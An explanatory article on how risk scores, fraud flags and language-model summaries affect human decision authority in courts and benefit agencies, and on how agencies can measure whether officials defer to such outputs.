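# Human decision authority when AI outputs shape legal and administrative decisions

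## What does it mean for a person to decide with an AI output in front of them?

Human decision authority, in law and public administration, is a person's right and ability to settle a case, such as by releasing a defendant, paying a benefit or granting asylum. Courts and agencies now often show that person the output of a computer system first. Such a system, called a decision aid, produces a score, a flag, a recommendation or a draft text, and the person then formally makes the decision. Decision aids range from points tables that a clerk could fill in by hand to large language models, which generate text on request. The institutions that use them usually say that a human makes the final decision. How far this is true depends on what happens between the output appearing and the person signing.

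### Three kinds of output

At a first court appearance in the United States, a judge decides whether an arrested person can go home before trial and on what terms. More than 60% of Americans live in places where judges can consult a risk assessment tool, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). One such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), can be worked out on paper. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists nine factors, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Points for each factor are added up to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk that the person misses court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner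 and colleagues, 2024) describes how a fixed formula in Dane County, Wisconsin, combines these results with local policy to recommend either cash bail, where the person must deposit money to leave jail, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

A fraud flag affects decisions earlier in the process, by determining which cases a person reviews. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, an advance before their first payment. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. A machine learning model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record of December 2025, the employee is not given a risk rating or told that a model referred the request.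 DWP also mixes in requests from a random control group to guard against reviewer bias. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), a diagram of the department's method, shows that payment is held during the review and that the reviewer's finding is fed back into the algorithm.

Language models produce a third kind of output, text. UK asylum officials work from interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more, and since April 2026 the Home Office, the interior ministry, has given them summaries written by a language model. A companion tool finds and summarises policy documents about the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in pilots during 2024, officials with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript. It found no change in the quality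 of decisions. But specialists had checked every summary beforehand and withdrawn 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, so the finding does not cover decisions made with those summaries.

The pilot summaries did not include references to the passages they were based on. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, both tools "create new text" for the official instead of indexing the sources. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* points out that new text can omit a fact that matters to the claim. The Home Office replies that officials must read all the evidence anyway, as the minister Alex Norris (2026) told Parliament in *Asylum*. If they do, the tool mostly saves them time when they need to refamiliarise themselves with a case; otherwise, they are using the summary in place of the evidence.

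### The stages of a decision

Suppose an official reviews benefit claims that each have a fraud score. Unlike the DWP reviewer, she can see the score. One claim scores 87 out of 100 because several earlier claimants gave the same address, which the model treats as a sign of fraud. A tenancy agreement in the file shows that the address is a hostel. She can pay the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence, and she has thirty other files waiting.

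Her decision looks like a single act but has at least five stages, and a decision aid can enter at any of them.

| Stage | The official's question | Outputs that enter here |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the case | Which claims need a close look? | Fraud flag |
| Finding facts | Does the applicant really live there? | Fraud score, risk score, interview summary |
| Applying the rule | Do these facts meet the conditions for the benefit? | Summary of policy documents |
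| Choosing the outcome | Pay, refuse or ask for more? | Recommendation, such as cash bail |
| Giving reasons | What goes in the letter to the applicant? | Draft text |

An output at the first stage can matter a great deal even when the person who decides afterwards is fully independent. The DWP employee judges each referral without a score, but does not choose which requests are referred. DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions, yet the same record compares the referred requests with others that are "approved automatically", so the human decision evidently covers only the referrals. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although reviewers then rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. A reviewer can clear an honest applicant but cannot undo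 the extra scrutiny or the delay, which had a median of one day.

At the fact-finding stage, the output is an alternative to the person's own reading of the case. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes this for judges. The tool's prediction is f(X), a function of recorded characteristics X such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is what the tool does not observe, such as remorse or the hostel agreement, and ε is noise, such as fatigue. The judge may therefore have more information than the tool and still predict worse. Some critics argue that inferential authority, the standing to say what the facts of a case show, passes to the model at this stage even if the person keeps authority over every later stage.

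A judge must also get from a prediction to a decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may weigh deterrence or retribution, which no forecast of rearrest covers. The PSA is paired with a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, so the judge receives both a prediction and a proposed outcome. People wrote the matrix, and it gives a score of 5 much of its influence. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes the general point that machine outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules even though the machine holds no office.

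### Formal and effective authority

The person who signs a decision has formal authority, which is the legal right to make the decision and the responsibility for it. Effective authority is actual control over the outcome, meaning that the person's knowledge and judgment affect it. The distinction is much older than current AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of it in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, where they called effective authority "real authority".

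In their model a principal, such as a chief executive, has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate investigates the candidates and recommends one. The principal learns the true payoffs with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she receives his favourite, worth αB on average, where α is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is

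E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself.

The middle term describes rubber-stamping. An uninformed principal still has the right to overrule her subordinate, but her own choice might be far worse than his, so she does best to approve what he proposes. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the subordinate's choice goes through in 72% of cases and the principal's own in 20%, even though he has no formal authority to decide. Overload and urgency give the subordinate more control, because both leave the principal less able to find things out.

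If the fraud score takes the subordinate's place, Aghion and Tirole's model explains why a conscientious official might go along with the 87, since she has thirty files to get through and no better information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same theory to AI in companies, where a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. The analogy is imperfect. The subordinate in the theory has his own interests and makes more effort when his superior is less likely to overrule him, but a scoring model has no such interests. He also knows the payoffs either exactly or not at all, whereas a fraud score is an estimate that may be wrong. The parameter α still applies, because a model that predicts past findings of fraud may serve a different aim from the benefit rules, which concern this applicant's entitlement.

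### In the loop without deciding

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before an automated output takes effect on a case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the phrase in exact causal terms. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default and they can step in to stop or change it. The paper compares the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

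On this definition, a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate even if it becomes routine, so an official who clicks "refuse" on every score above 80 is fully in the loop. Baum and Laux separate this from how much she relies on the system to form her judgement. The DWP reviewer who never sees a score relies little on the system, while an asylum official who knew an interview only from its summary would rely on it heavily.

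Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to overlook what it misses, without giving other information its due weight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes the classic definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Over-reliance is narrower and means following the output when it is wrong, while under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. If the official refuses the hostel claim because of the 87 and never opens the tenancy agreement, she shows automation bias. If the applicant was honest, she has also over-relied on the output. If the applicant was a fraudster, she has not over-relied, and a count of wrong decisions would not reveal her carelessness.

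### Four conditions for effective authority

A human-centred account of decision authority starts from what the person needs in order to have effective control. It comes to four conditions.

1. The person has the information: the evidence in the case, and some idea of what the output leaves out.
2. The person has the competence to judge that evidence and to notice when the output is probably wrong.
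3. The person has the time and the power to depart from the output, which is to say, to make an override.
4. The person has reasons of their own for the decision and can defend them.

The benefits official could meet some of these conditions and fail others. The tenancy agreement might be in another database, she might not know that hostels produce shared addresses, or her manager might count overrides against her. Time and power belong together because a right to depart from the output is of little use to someone without time to look for grounds. Aghion and Tirole remark that outside members of a thesis jury who become involved only when the thesis arrives usually have to accept it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns research teams, sets a similar standard for approval: the person must be able to inspect evidence and objections, request further checks and genuinely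 override. Without these abilities, people may be blamed for results they could not control.

Sterz and colleagues propose a similar list of conditions. Their overseer needs causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions, which roughly means wanting to reduce the risk. They chose these conditions because they take risk reduction to be the main purpose of oversight. A legal decision must also serve an applicant who may want to contest it, and "the score was 87" gives her very little to contest. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises this objection to accounts that consider only the decision-maker, and examines whether the person being judged still has room to understand and question what is happening. The fourth condition on the earlier list partly addresses this objection, because an applicant can challenge the reasons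 an official gives in defence of a decision.

Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee a good decision. An official who meets them may still override a correct score, and an agency that cared only about its error rate might prefer that she did not. The conditions determine who is deciding, but whether that person decides better than the model is an empirical question. The aim of having a person decide can conflict with the aim of deciding accurately.

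### What "operational" demands

*Humanwashing* (2026) quotes the scholar Ben Green's complaint that policies of human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The four conditions would rest on the same assumption if they remained ideals. A condition is operational only if somebody can observe it, a rule can require it before the system goes into use, and an auditor or a court can check it afterwards. "The official records a finding on the address before the score appears" meets this standard, but "Officials shall exercise independent judgement" does not, because nobody can see whether it happened.

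Even when a rule clearly requires human review, the records may not show whether it happened. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes an employer whose software marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions. Because the review requirement was in place and a human made every rejection, an auditor would need evidence of how the manager treated each candidate, such as the time spent on their responses, to detect the problem.

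Agreement between a person's decision and the output is an equally poor guide to whether the person deferred to it. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the Dane County judge the PSA in a random selection of hearings and withheld it in the others. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 75% of cases with the PSA, and matched what it would have recommended in about 70% of cases without it.

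## Does the power to draw conclusions pass from people to models?

The Dane County judge agreed with the tool nearly as often without seeing its output, so the tool probably determined the outcome in few of those cases. Some legal scholars still worry that an official can keep formal authority but lose inferential authority, because the model has already drawn the conclusion on which the decision rests. Counts of agreement would barely reveal this loss. The scholars' argument has five steps, which the example of the benefits official with the score of 87 can illustrate.

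### From a target to a reason

Designers choose what a model predicts. This has to be an outcome that somebody recorded, such as a past finding of fraud or a new arrest, because a model cannot learn who deserves a benefit or who is dangerous. Designers also choose the cut-off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool's raw output is a probability, such as 65%, which somebody has to turn into a label such as "high risk". Data cannot settle whether the cut-off belongs at 20% or at 45%. A lower cut-off labels more people who would reoffend, but also more people who would not. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that reasonable people will disagree about this trade-off because it depends on contested matters, such as what prison does to a person's employment and mental health. Whoever sets the cut-off takes a position on these matters before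 a judge sees the label.

Second, the model takes a pattern from past cases. In machine learning, training means fitting many versions of the function f(X) to the records and keeping the one with the smallest prediction error. People did more of this work for most of the tools that courts use. The PSA's points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The opaque machine learning models that dominate the debate are therefore rare in criminal courts, although machine learning does produce the DWP's fraud model and the Home Office's summaries.

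Third, the score looks like a finding. The 87 reflects what happened in earlier claims that resembled this one, but it appears on the file where an investigator's conclusion might appear. Fourth, the score changes how the official reads the rest of the file. A shared address that could have meant a hostel now suggests a fraud ring, and the tenancy agreement starts to look forged. Fifth, she writes reasons that fit this reading. Her letter says she doubts that the applicant lives at the address but leaves out the score that made her doubt it.

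Officials can write reasons to fit a model's output and still draw their own conclusions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, invoked risk scores selectively to legitimize punitive sanctions. This looks more like selective adherence, which means following an output mainly when it agrees with what one already believed. The judges may have kept their inferential authority and used the scores to defend conclusions they had already reached.

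### Two ways to justify a conclusion

A legal conclusion needs a rule, facts that meet the rule's conditions and reasons that connect the two, while a statistical conclusion needs a model whose outputs fit the outcomes over many cases. One measure of fit is calibration. If a well-calibrated model estimates a 10% risk of reoffending for each person in a group, about 10% of the group reoffend.

Suppose that an applicant's score of 87 is a well-calibrated 87% probability of fraud. About 13 of every 100 applicants with that score are honest, and the model makes no statistical error in giving them an 87. But an official who refuses all 100 because of the score makes about 13 legal errors, since the benefit rules require her to consider each applicant's own circumstances. More data might improve the estimate, but it would not give her a reason to think that this particular applicant is one of the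 fraudulent ones.

The contrast is less sharp than critics sometimes suggest, because legal fact-finding is uncertain too. An official who disbelieves applicants after interviewing them may be wrong more than 13% of the time. It is also not obvious what is wrong with using other people's cases as evidence. Some critics say that it violates a right to be "treated as an individual". Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, suggests that this right is really a claim to a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of living under law. On that reading, the 87 is objectionable because honest people in hostels would repeatedly bear the burden of the model's mistakes.

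### Who owes the reasons

Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, and that AI sometimes makes this harder. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which civil servants reviewed claims flagged by a system without any information about why it had given them their scores. A reviewer in that position can repeat the system's conclusion but cannot defend it. If she investigates the claim afresh, the reasoning is her own, and the flag has only determined which claim she reviews.

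Language models make the duty to give reasons look easier to satisfy, because they can write the reasons too. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google cloud service in rulings on unemployment benefits. The tool would analyse hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review every recommendation. A referee who agreed would only have to sign it, but one who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy.

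Experts quoted in press coverage of the plan worried mostly about factual errors, which a court might be unable to correct because it must defer to the referee. Carefully checking every asserted fact could address that worry. Pasquale would object even if every draft were accurate, because he thinks a person who loses a case is owed a decision-maker who has thought about it.

Pasquale gives two replies to the objection that judges have always used clerks. First, a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and has no felt understanding of what a refusal does to someone. Second, the law sometimes requires decision-makers to use their own minds. Australian judges, for example, held that a minister with a duty to "consider" people's representations could not rely on a summary. The second reply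 is stronger because a duty to think for oneself rules out relying on even a brilliant human clerk, so it does not depend on how good a model's legal analysis is. The way a model produces text does not establish the quality of that analysis, which may keep improving.

Such a duty is expensive, and Pasquale would not apply it to a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light or to an online fishing licence, as long as people can appeal to a human. He would require a minister to read only the core arguments of a 700-page submission and the supporting points that could decide the case. Adam Samaha, a law professor whom Pasquale cites, is more tolerant of rubber-stamping and defends some of it as a way to get good enough decisions at a tolerable cost. Samaha also has reservations about "thoughtfulness audits", partly because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify.

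*Ghostwriting the Government* (Dooling 2025) argues that an official who signs reasons she did not write can violate a duty to reason, even if she agrees with them, because writing is linked to thinking. Judges sometimes find that their first view of a case will not "write", because trying to set it down exposes a problem. Someone who skips the writing can easily skip the thinking too. Dooling's shorter essay, *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, extends the argument to editing, since a busy official will be tempted to accept the draft's framing. Her main concern is rulemaking, where American regulators have a stronger legal duty than judges to put their reasons in writing. She cites a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, to delete half of all federal regulations. The plan promised to keep a human in the loop by having lawyers spend 30 minutes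 on each proposed and final rule.

Dooling regards a rule as the product of the whole agency, so cabinet secretaries need not draft rules themselves. Agency staff may write them, but outside interests may not, and she counts AI systems among the outsiders. This distinction is hard to defend, because a secretary who signs a staff draft has not done the thinking either. The staff draft must be acceptable because somebody inside the agency worked through the problem and can answer for the result. The argument is stricter for a benefits referee who decides alone, because nobody else will have worked through the reasons if she has not.

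### Experts and shortcuts

Officials relied on other people's inferences long before they had computers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) begins its account of the United States in 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railroads because judges and legislators could not keep up with the industry. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the Supreme Court's deliberations on a technical emissions case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The law responded by requiring agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information, rather than by making judges redo the science. It could presumably require the same when an agency relies on a model.

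Caputo thinks that AI could even make agencies easier to scrutinise. Existing safeguards have piled up so much that one revision of an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change a single number. AI could translate technical material and expose the assumptions behind a conclusion, so that courts and the public could question records too large for them to read. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing and versions. Some changes to a model would count as changes to the rule it applies and require new procedure, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools against set standards.

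Others expect the opposite. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that AI could make federal decisions harder to explain and defend. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey go much further, arguing that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with the rule of law. That seems too sweeping, since a points table like the PSA is easier to inspect than a judge's intuition. Caputo's scheme is still a proposal, though, and it suits questions about whole systems better than questions about individual cases. An audit could establish that thirteen in a hundred applicants who score 87 are honest, but the hostel resident needs to know why the official did not believe her.

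The reasons people give may also have little to do with how they decide. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026) describes a "realist objection" that if human adjudication is often opaque and its reasons come afterwards, machines should not be held to an ideal that tribunals fail to meet. Research on bail gives this objection some support. The psychologists Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton gave English magistrates hypothetical bail cases and reported in 2001 that a simple rule using very few facts described their decisions at least as well as models that weighed all the information. Dhami later observed hearings in two London courts and found that a short checklist, based largely on what the prosecution, the police and earlier courts had done, predicted most of the outcomes.

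These findings suggest that officials do not reliably weigh the whole file even without a score, and that magistrates had already handed some of their authority to draw conclusions to prosecutors and the police. Such deference is still a failing, however common it is. But the defence can at least respond to a prosecutor who argues in open court, whereas an applicant who never learns of the score of 87 cannot contest it.

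### Judges who are unsure what they ought to do

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, raises a problem that, unlike the realist objection, applies even to judges who do their job well. People who want machines to explain themselves usually want a justification that matches how the decision came about, not just a plausible one. Cox calls this an aligned explanation. Human judges often cannot give one either, because of normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. It can remain even when all the facts are known.

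Suppose that a judge is 60% confident that the plain text of a statute should govern a case, so that the claimant loses, and 40% confident that its purpose should govern, so that she wins. If the text is the right guide, a ruling for the claimant is a small mistake, with a cost of 1. If the purpose is the right guide, a ruling against her is a grave mistake, with a cost of 10. The expected costs are

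ruling against her: 0.4 × 10 = 4

ruling for her: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

A judge who takes both possibilities seriously rules for the claimant, although she thinks the other theory is more likely to be right. Cox (2023) argued that a judge should sometimes follow a jurisprudence other than the one she prefers, and used expected utility, the method in this example, to show how hard a full solution would be. One difficulty is that the losses of 1 and 10 come from different theories, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them. In her written opinion, the judge will probably argue from the statute's purpose and never mention the 60%.

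Cox concludes that the demand for aligned explanations gives no reason to prefer a human judge. This seriously weakens any version of the inferential authority claim that requires published reasons to record exactly how the judge reasoned. It weakens Cofone's version less, because that version is about defending a decision. The judge in the example can defend hers because she has worked through the argument from purpose and gives it real weight.

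Cox is equally critical of the other side, including the law professors Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese, who argue in different ways that people are owed a better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. Their view assumes that somebody knows what "better" means. Developers who are unsure usually have to pick an objective and build it in, and Cox argues that simply picking one is irrational because it ignores the stakes. A machine built on the 60% theory would rule against the claimant however grave the possible injustice. Simply picking also violates dominance, the principle that one should choose an option that is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. If the built-in theory ranks two outcomes equally, the machine has no basis for choosing the one that is better on the rival theory.

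### Accuracy and the right to decide

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a correct decision, the model might make correct decisions more often than the official. If she is right about 70 claims in a hundred and the model about 80, always deferring to it would mean ten fewer wrong decisions per hundred claims. A critic who cares about applicants should arguably want her to defer.

The evidence for today's court tools is weaker than in that example. Accuracy alone can make a tool look better than it is. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often use a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six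 pretrial tools, including the PSA, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, and describe comparisons between tools and human judgement as mixed. But models are likely to improve, so a reply to the accuracy objection should not depend on the model being mediocre.

Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish who may hold power from how that person should use it and for what ends. Accuracy concerns how power is used. If you are an excellent investor and your friend spends impulsively, you would manage your friend's money better, but this does not entitle you to manage it. Likewise, a risk tool's accuracy cannot explain why its maker should have a say in who goes to jail. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, in effect transferred some of the state's power over pretrial detention to its maker, Northpointe. In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*,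 Avery (2026) similarly asks whether AI output would be law in the full sense even if it replicated human legal reasoning perfectly.

The comparison with a friend's finances is imperfect, because your friend has a right to manage her own money, while a benefit applicant has no right to decide her own claim. Somebody else must decide it, and the official already has the authority to do so. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves assume that existing legitimate powers need no fresh justification. Their argument therefore shows that accuracy does not entitle Northpointe to decide, but not that an authorised official does wrong by relying on an accurate tool. They reply that a tool can change an official's power enough to create a new relationship with the people subject to it, and that this relationship needs its own justification. Consent will rarely provide one, because a defendant cannot choose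 a court that doesn't use the tool. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, and a legislature could perhaps give a score a defined role in a decision.

Even then, the official would need a reason to rely on the score in the case before her. A respectable reason would be that the model has been right more often than she has and that she found nothing in the file that it would have missed, but she can honestly give that reason only if she has looked at the file.

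### Influence without examination

The claim about inferential authority is partly empirical and partly normative. The empirical part is that outputs change what officials decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which counts against any wholesale transfer of power in the courts that use them. Their review does not cover drafts written by language models, which can supply the reasons as well as the result. The normative part is that officials should not let outputs change their decisions without examining them. Measuring effects cannot establish this, because it depends on what officials owe the people they judge.

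An output can change a decision without replacing the official's judgement. Suppose a score of 87 prompts a benefits official to telephone the hostel an applicant gave as an address, and she learns that it closed two years ago. If she gives the applicant a chance to explain and then refuses the claim, the score has changed the outcome, but she can justify the refusal from the facts without mentioning the score. A colleague who distrusts every hostel address might have refused the same claim without a score. If he sees the 87 and signs the refusal without opening the file, a comparison of outcomes with and without the score will show no effect, even though he never examined the evidence.

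## How can one tell whether the person or the model is deciding?

An agency that wants to know whether an official or the model is deciding its cases usually starts with its records of each output and final decision. From these it can calculate an agreement rate (the share of decisions that match the output) and an override rate (the share that depart from it), but neither rate shows whether the official examined the file. If the system recommends one of two outcomes, the two rates add up to 100%, so they contain the same information.

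### Three reviewers

Suppose a model recommends paying or refusing each of 1,000 claims, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. Reviewer A never overrides the model. Reviewer B overrides 100 recommendations, 70 of which are wrong. Reviewer C also overrides 100 but picks them at random, so only about 10 of them are wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
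| A | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 940 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 820 |

B and C have the same override rate, but she improves on the model by 40 claims and he makes it worse by 80. A manager who required an override rate of at least 5%, as proof that nobody was rubber-stamping, would approve of both. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how little the rate reveals. With this model, someone who overrides 100 claims could end up with anything from 800 to 1,000 correct decisions. They also show what happens to a reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is p and the reviewer follows a share a of its outputs, the expected accuracy is

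a·p + (1 − a)·(1 − p).

For C this gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. As long as the model is right more than half the time, such a reviewer does worse with every additional override.

Accuracy does not show who is deciding either. A may have signed everything without reading it, or she may have studied every file and made the same 100 mistakes as the model. C changes 100 outcomes, but he does not use anything he knows about the claims to choose which ones, so he has no more effective authority than someone tossing a coin.

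### Recording a first answer

Asking reviewers for an answer before they see the output is one way to separate agreement from deference. The switch rate is the share of cases in which they change their answer after seeing the output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, eight of which used this measure, and points out that it doesn't account for whether the output was right. A switch may correct a mistake or introduce one. A low switch rate may come from stubbornness or from first answers that already matched the output.

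Where the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the output:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (output − first answer).

An official who first puts the probability of fraud at 30%, sees a score of 87 and settles on 60% has moved 30 of the 57 points towards the score, giving it a weight of about 0.53. This weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the score. It also does not show whether she relied on the score too much, since that depends on how good the score is compared with her own estimate.

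Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count right and wrong outputs separately. They leave out cases where the first answer and the output agree, because nobody can then tell which one the person relied on. Two rates remain:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the output was right, the share in which the person switched.
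- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the output was wrong, the share in which the person did not switch.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. They measured AI reliance, which is how often people switched to right advice, and self-reliance, which is how often people kept a right answer despite wrong advice. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. Participants who received advice without explanations scored 29.6% for AI reliance and 71.9% for self-reliance, so they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the self-reliance score as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants mostly kept their first answers whatever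 the advice was. Other participants also saw which words had most affected the AI's classification. They switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, which is better evidence that people could tell the two apart, though the gap is still modest.

A single score that combines how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice can hide which of the two changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations had made them more willing to follow advice in general, and the gain came from cases where the advice was right. The trade-off was sharper in *Evaluating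 the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), where explanations that included examples increased reliance on right advice but weakened people's resistance to wrong advice.

Sorting cases by whether the output proved right also has a deeper flaw. It counts bad luck as bad judgement, since a person who follows a sound 87% estimate will sometimes be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks only at cases where the person and the model disagree, and compares how often the person follows the model with how often an ideally rational person would, given the same information. It then divides the lost accuracy into the part due to following the model too often or too rarely and the part due to following it in the wrong cases. These two faults need different remedies. Reviewer C already overrides the model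 as often as it errs, but he overrides it on the wrong claims, so a warning to be more sceptical would only lead him to make more mistakes.

All these measures need a first answer, which most offices never record. Asking for one also changes the work, because people may become attached to what they wrote, as Schoeffer and colleagues note. The measures suit outputs that a person can accept or reject, and Raees and Papangelis found little work on measuring reliance on generated text. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used lay participants. Counting the changes to a draft decision letter would mislead, because an official can rewrite half the sentences and keep the conclusion, or reverse the decision by deleting the word "not".

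### Influence

A more direct approach is to ask what the same person would have done with a different output. For a given file, the influence of an output can be defined as

P(refuse | the file with "high risk") − P(refuse | the same file with "low risk").

If 70% of officials refuse the hostel claim when it carries a high-risk label and 20% refuse it when it carries a low-risk one, the influence is 0.5, the difference between the two rates. A value of 0 means the output makes no difference, and 1 means it fully determines the decision. In a court, the adverse decision would be detention or bail instead of refusal.

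The three reviewers differ greatly on this measure. A never overrides the model, but its influence on her is 1 if she signs whatever it recommends and 0 if she reads each file and would have reached the same result anyway. C overrides the model 100 times, yet its influence on him is 0.8, because he refuses 90% of the claims it recommends refusing and 10% of those it recommends paying. B follows about 97% of right outputs and only 30% of wrong ones. If she treated a switched output as she treats the model's real mistakes, then on a claim that she ought to refuse, she would refuse about 97% of the time with the right output and 70% with the wrong one, so the influence would be about 0.27.

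An official may have good reason to give weight to an accurate score, so high influence is not always a fault. It is more worrying if the evidence has no influence. An agency could test for this by keeping the score fixed and changing the file, for instance by removing the hostel resident's tenancy agreement. If officials refuse the claim equally often with and without the agreement, they are not using it. This test would also expose C, whose decisions depend on the output and chance but never on the file.

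Nobody can read the same file afresh twice, so researchers have to estimate influence as an average over many people or cases, randomly assigning an output to each. They can do this with invented files. In live cases, a false "high risk" label could make an honest person lose money or liberty, so agencies more often randomise whether the official sees the real output. This measures the effect of seeing an output compared with seeing none, which is slightly different from the effect of seeing one output instead of another. The small rise in agreement that Ben-Michael and colleagues found in Dane County is an effect of seeing an output compared with seeing none.

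### When the model is rarely wrong

Suppose the developers improve the model so that it errs on only 10 of the 1,000 claims. Reviewer A now gets 990 right without doing anything. If B is as good as before, she still catches 70% of the wrong outputs, now 7, and overrides about 3.3% of the right ones, now 33. She finishes with 964 correct decisions, 26 fewer than A. Before the improvement, 70% of her overrides were justified, and now fewer than 18% are. Her skill has not changed, but she has far fewer errors to catch and slightly more right outputs to override by mistake.

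To improve on this model, B would have to override fewer than 7 of the 990 right outputs while catching 7 of the 10 wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues' analysis implies that anyone who overrides more than 20 of the 1,000 claims must do worse than the model, because at most 10 of those overrides can be right.

The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to spot, from random errors, which follow no pattern. A model that flags every hostel makes a systematic error, and an experienced official would soon notice it. Once the developers have fixed it, a larger share of the remaining errors is likely to be random. Officials also get less practice at spotting errors, since they see one wrong output in every hundred claims instead of one in ten. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people quickly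 came to over-rely on highly accurate automation.

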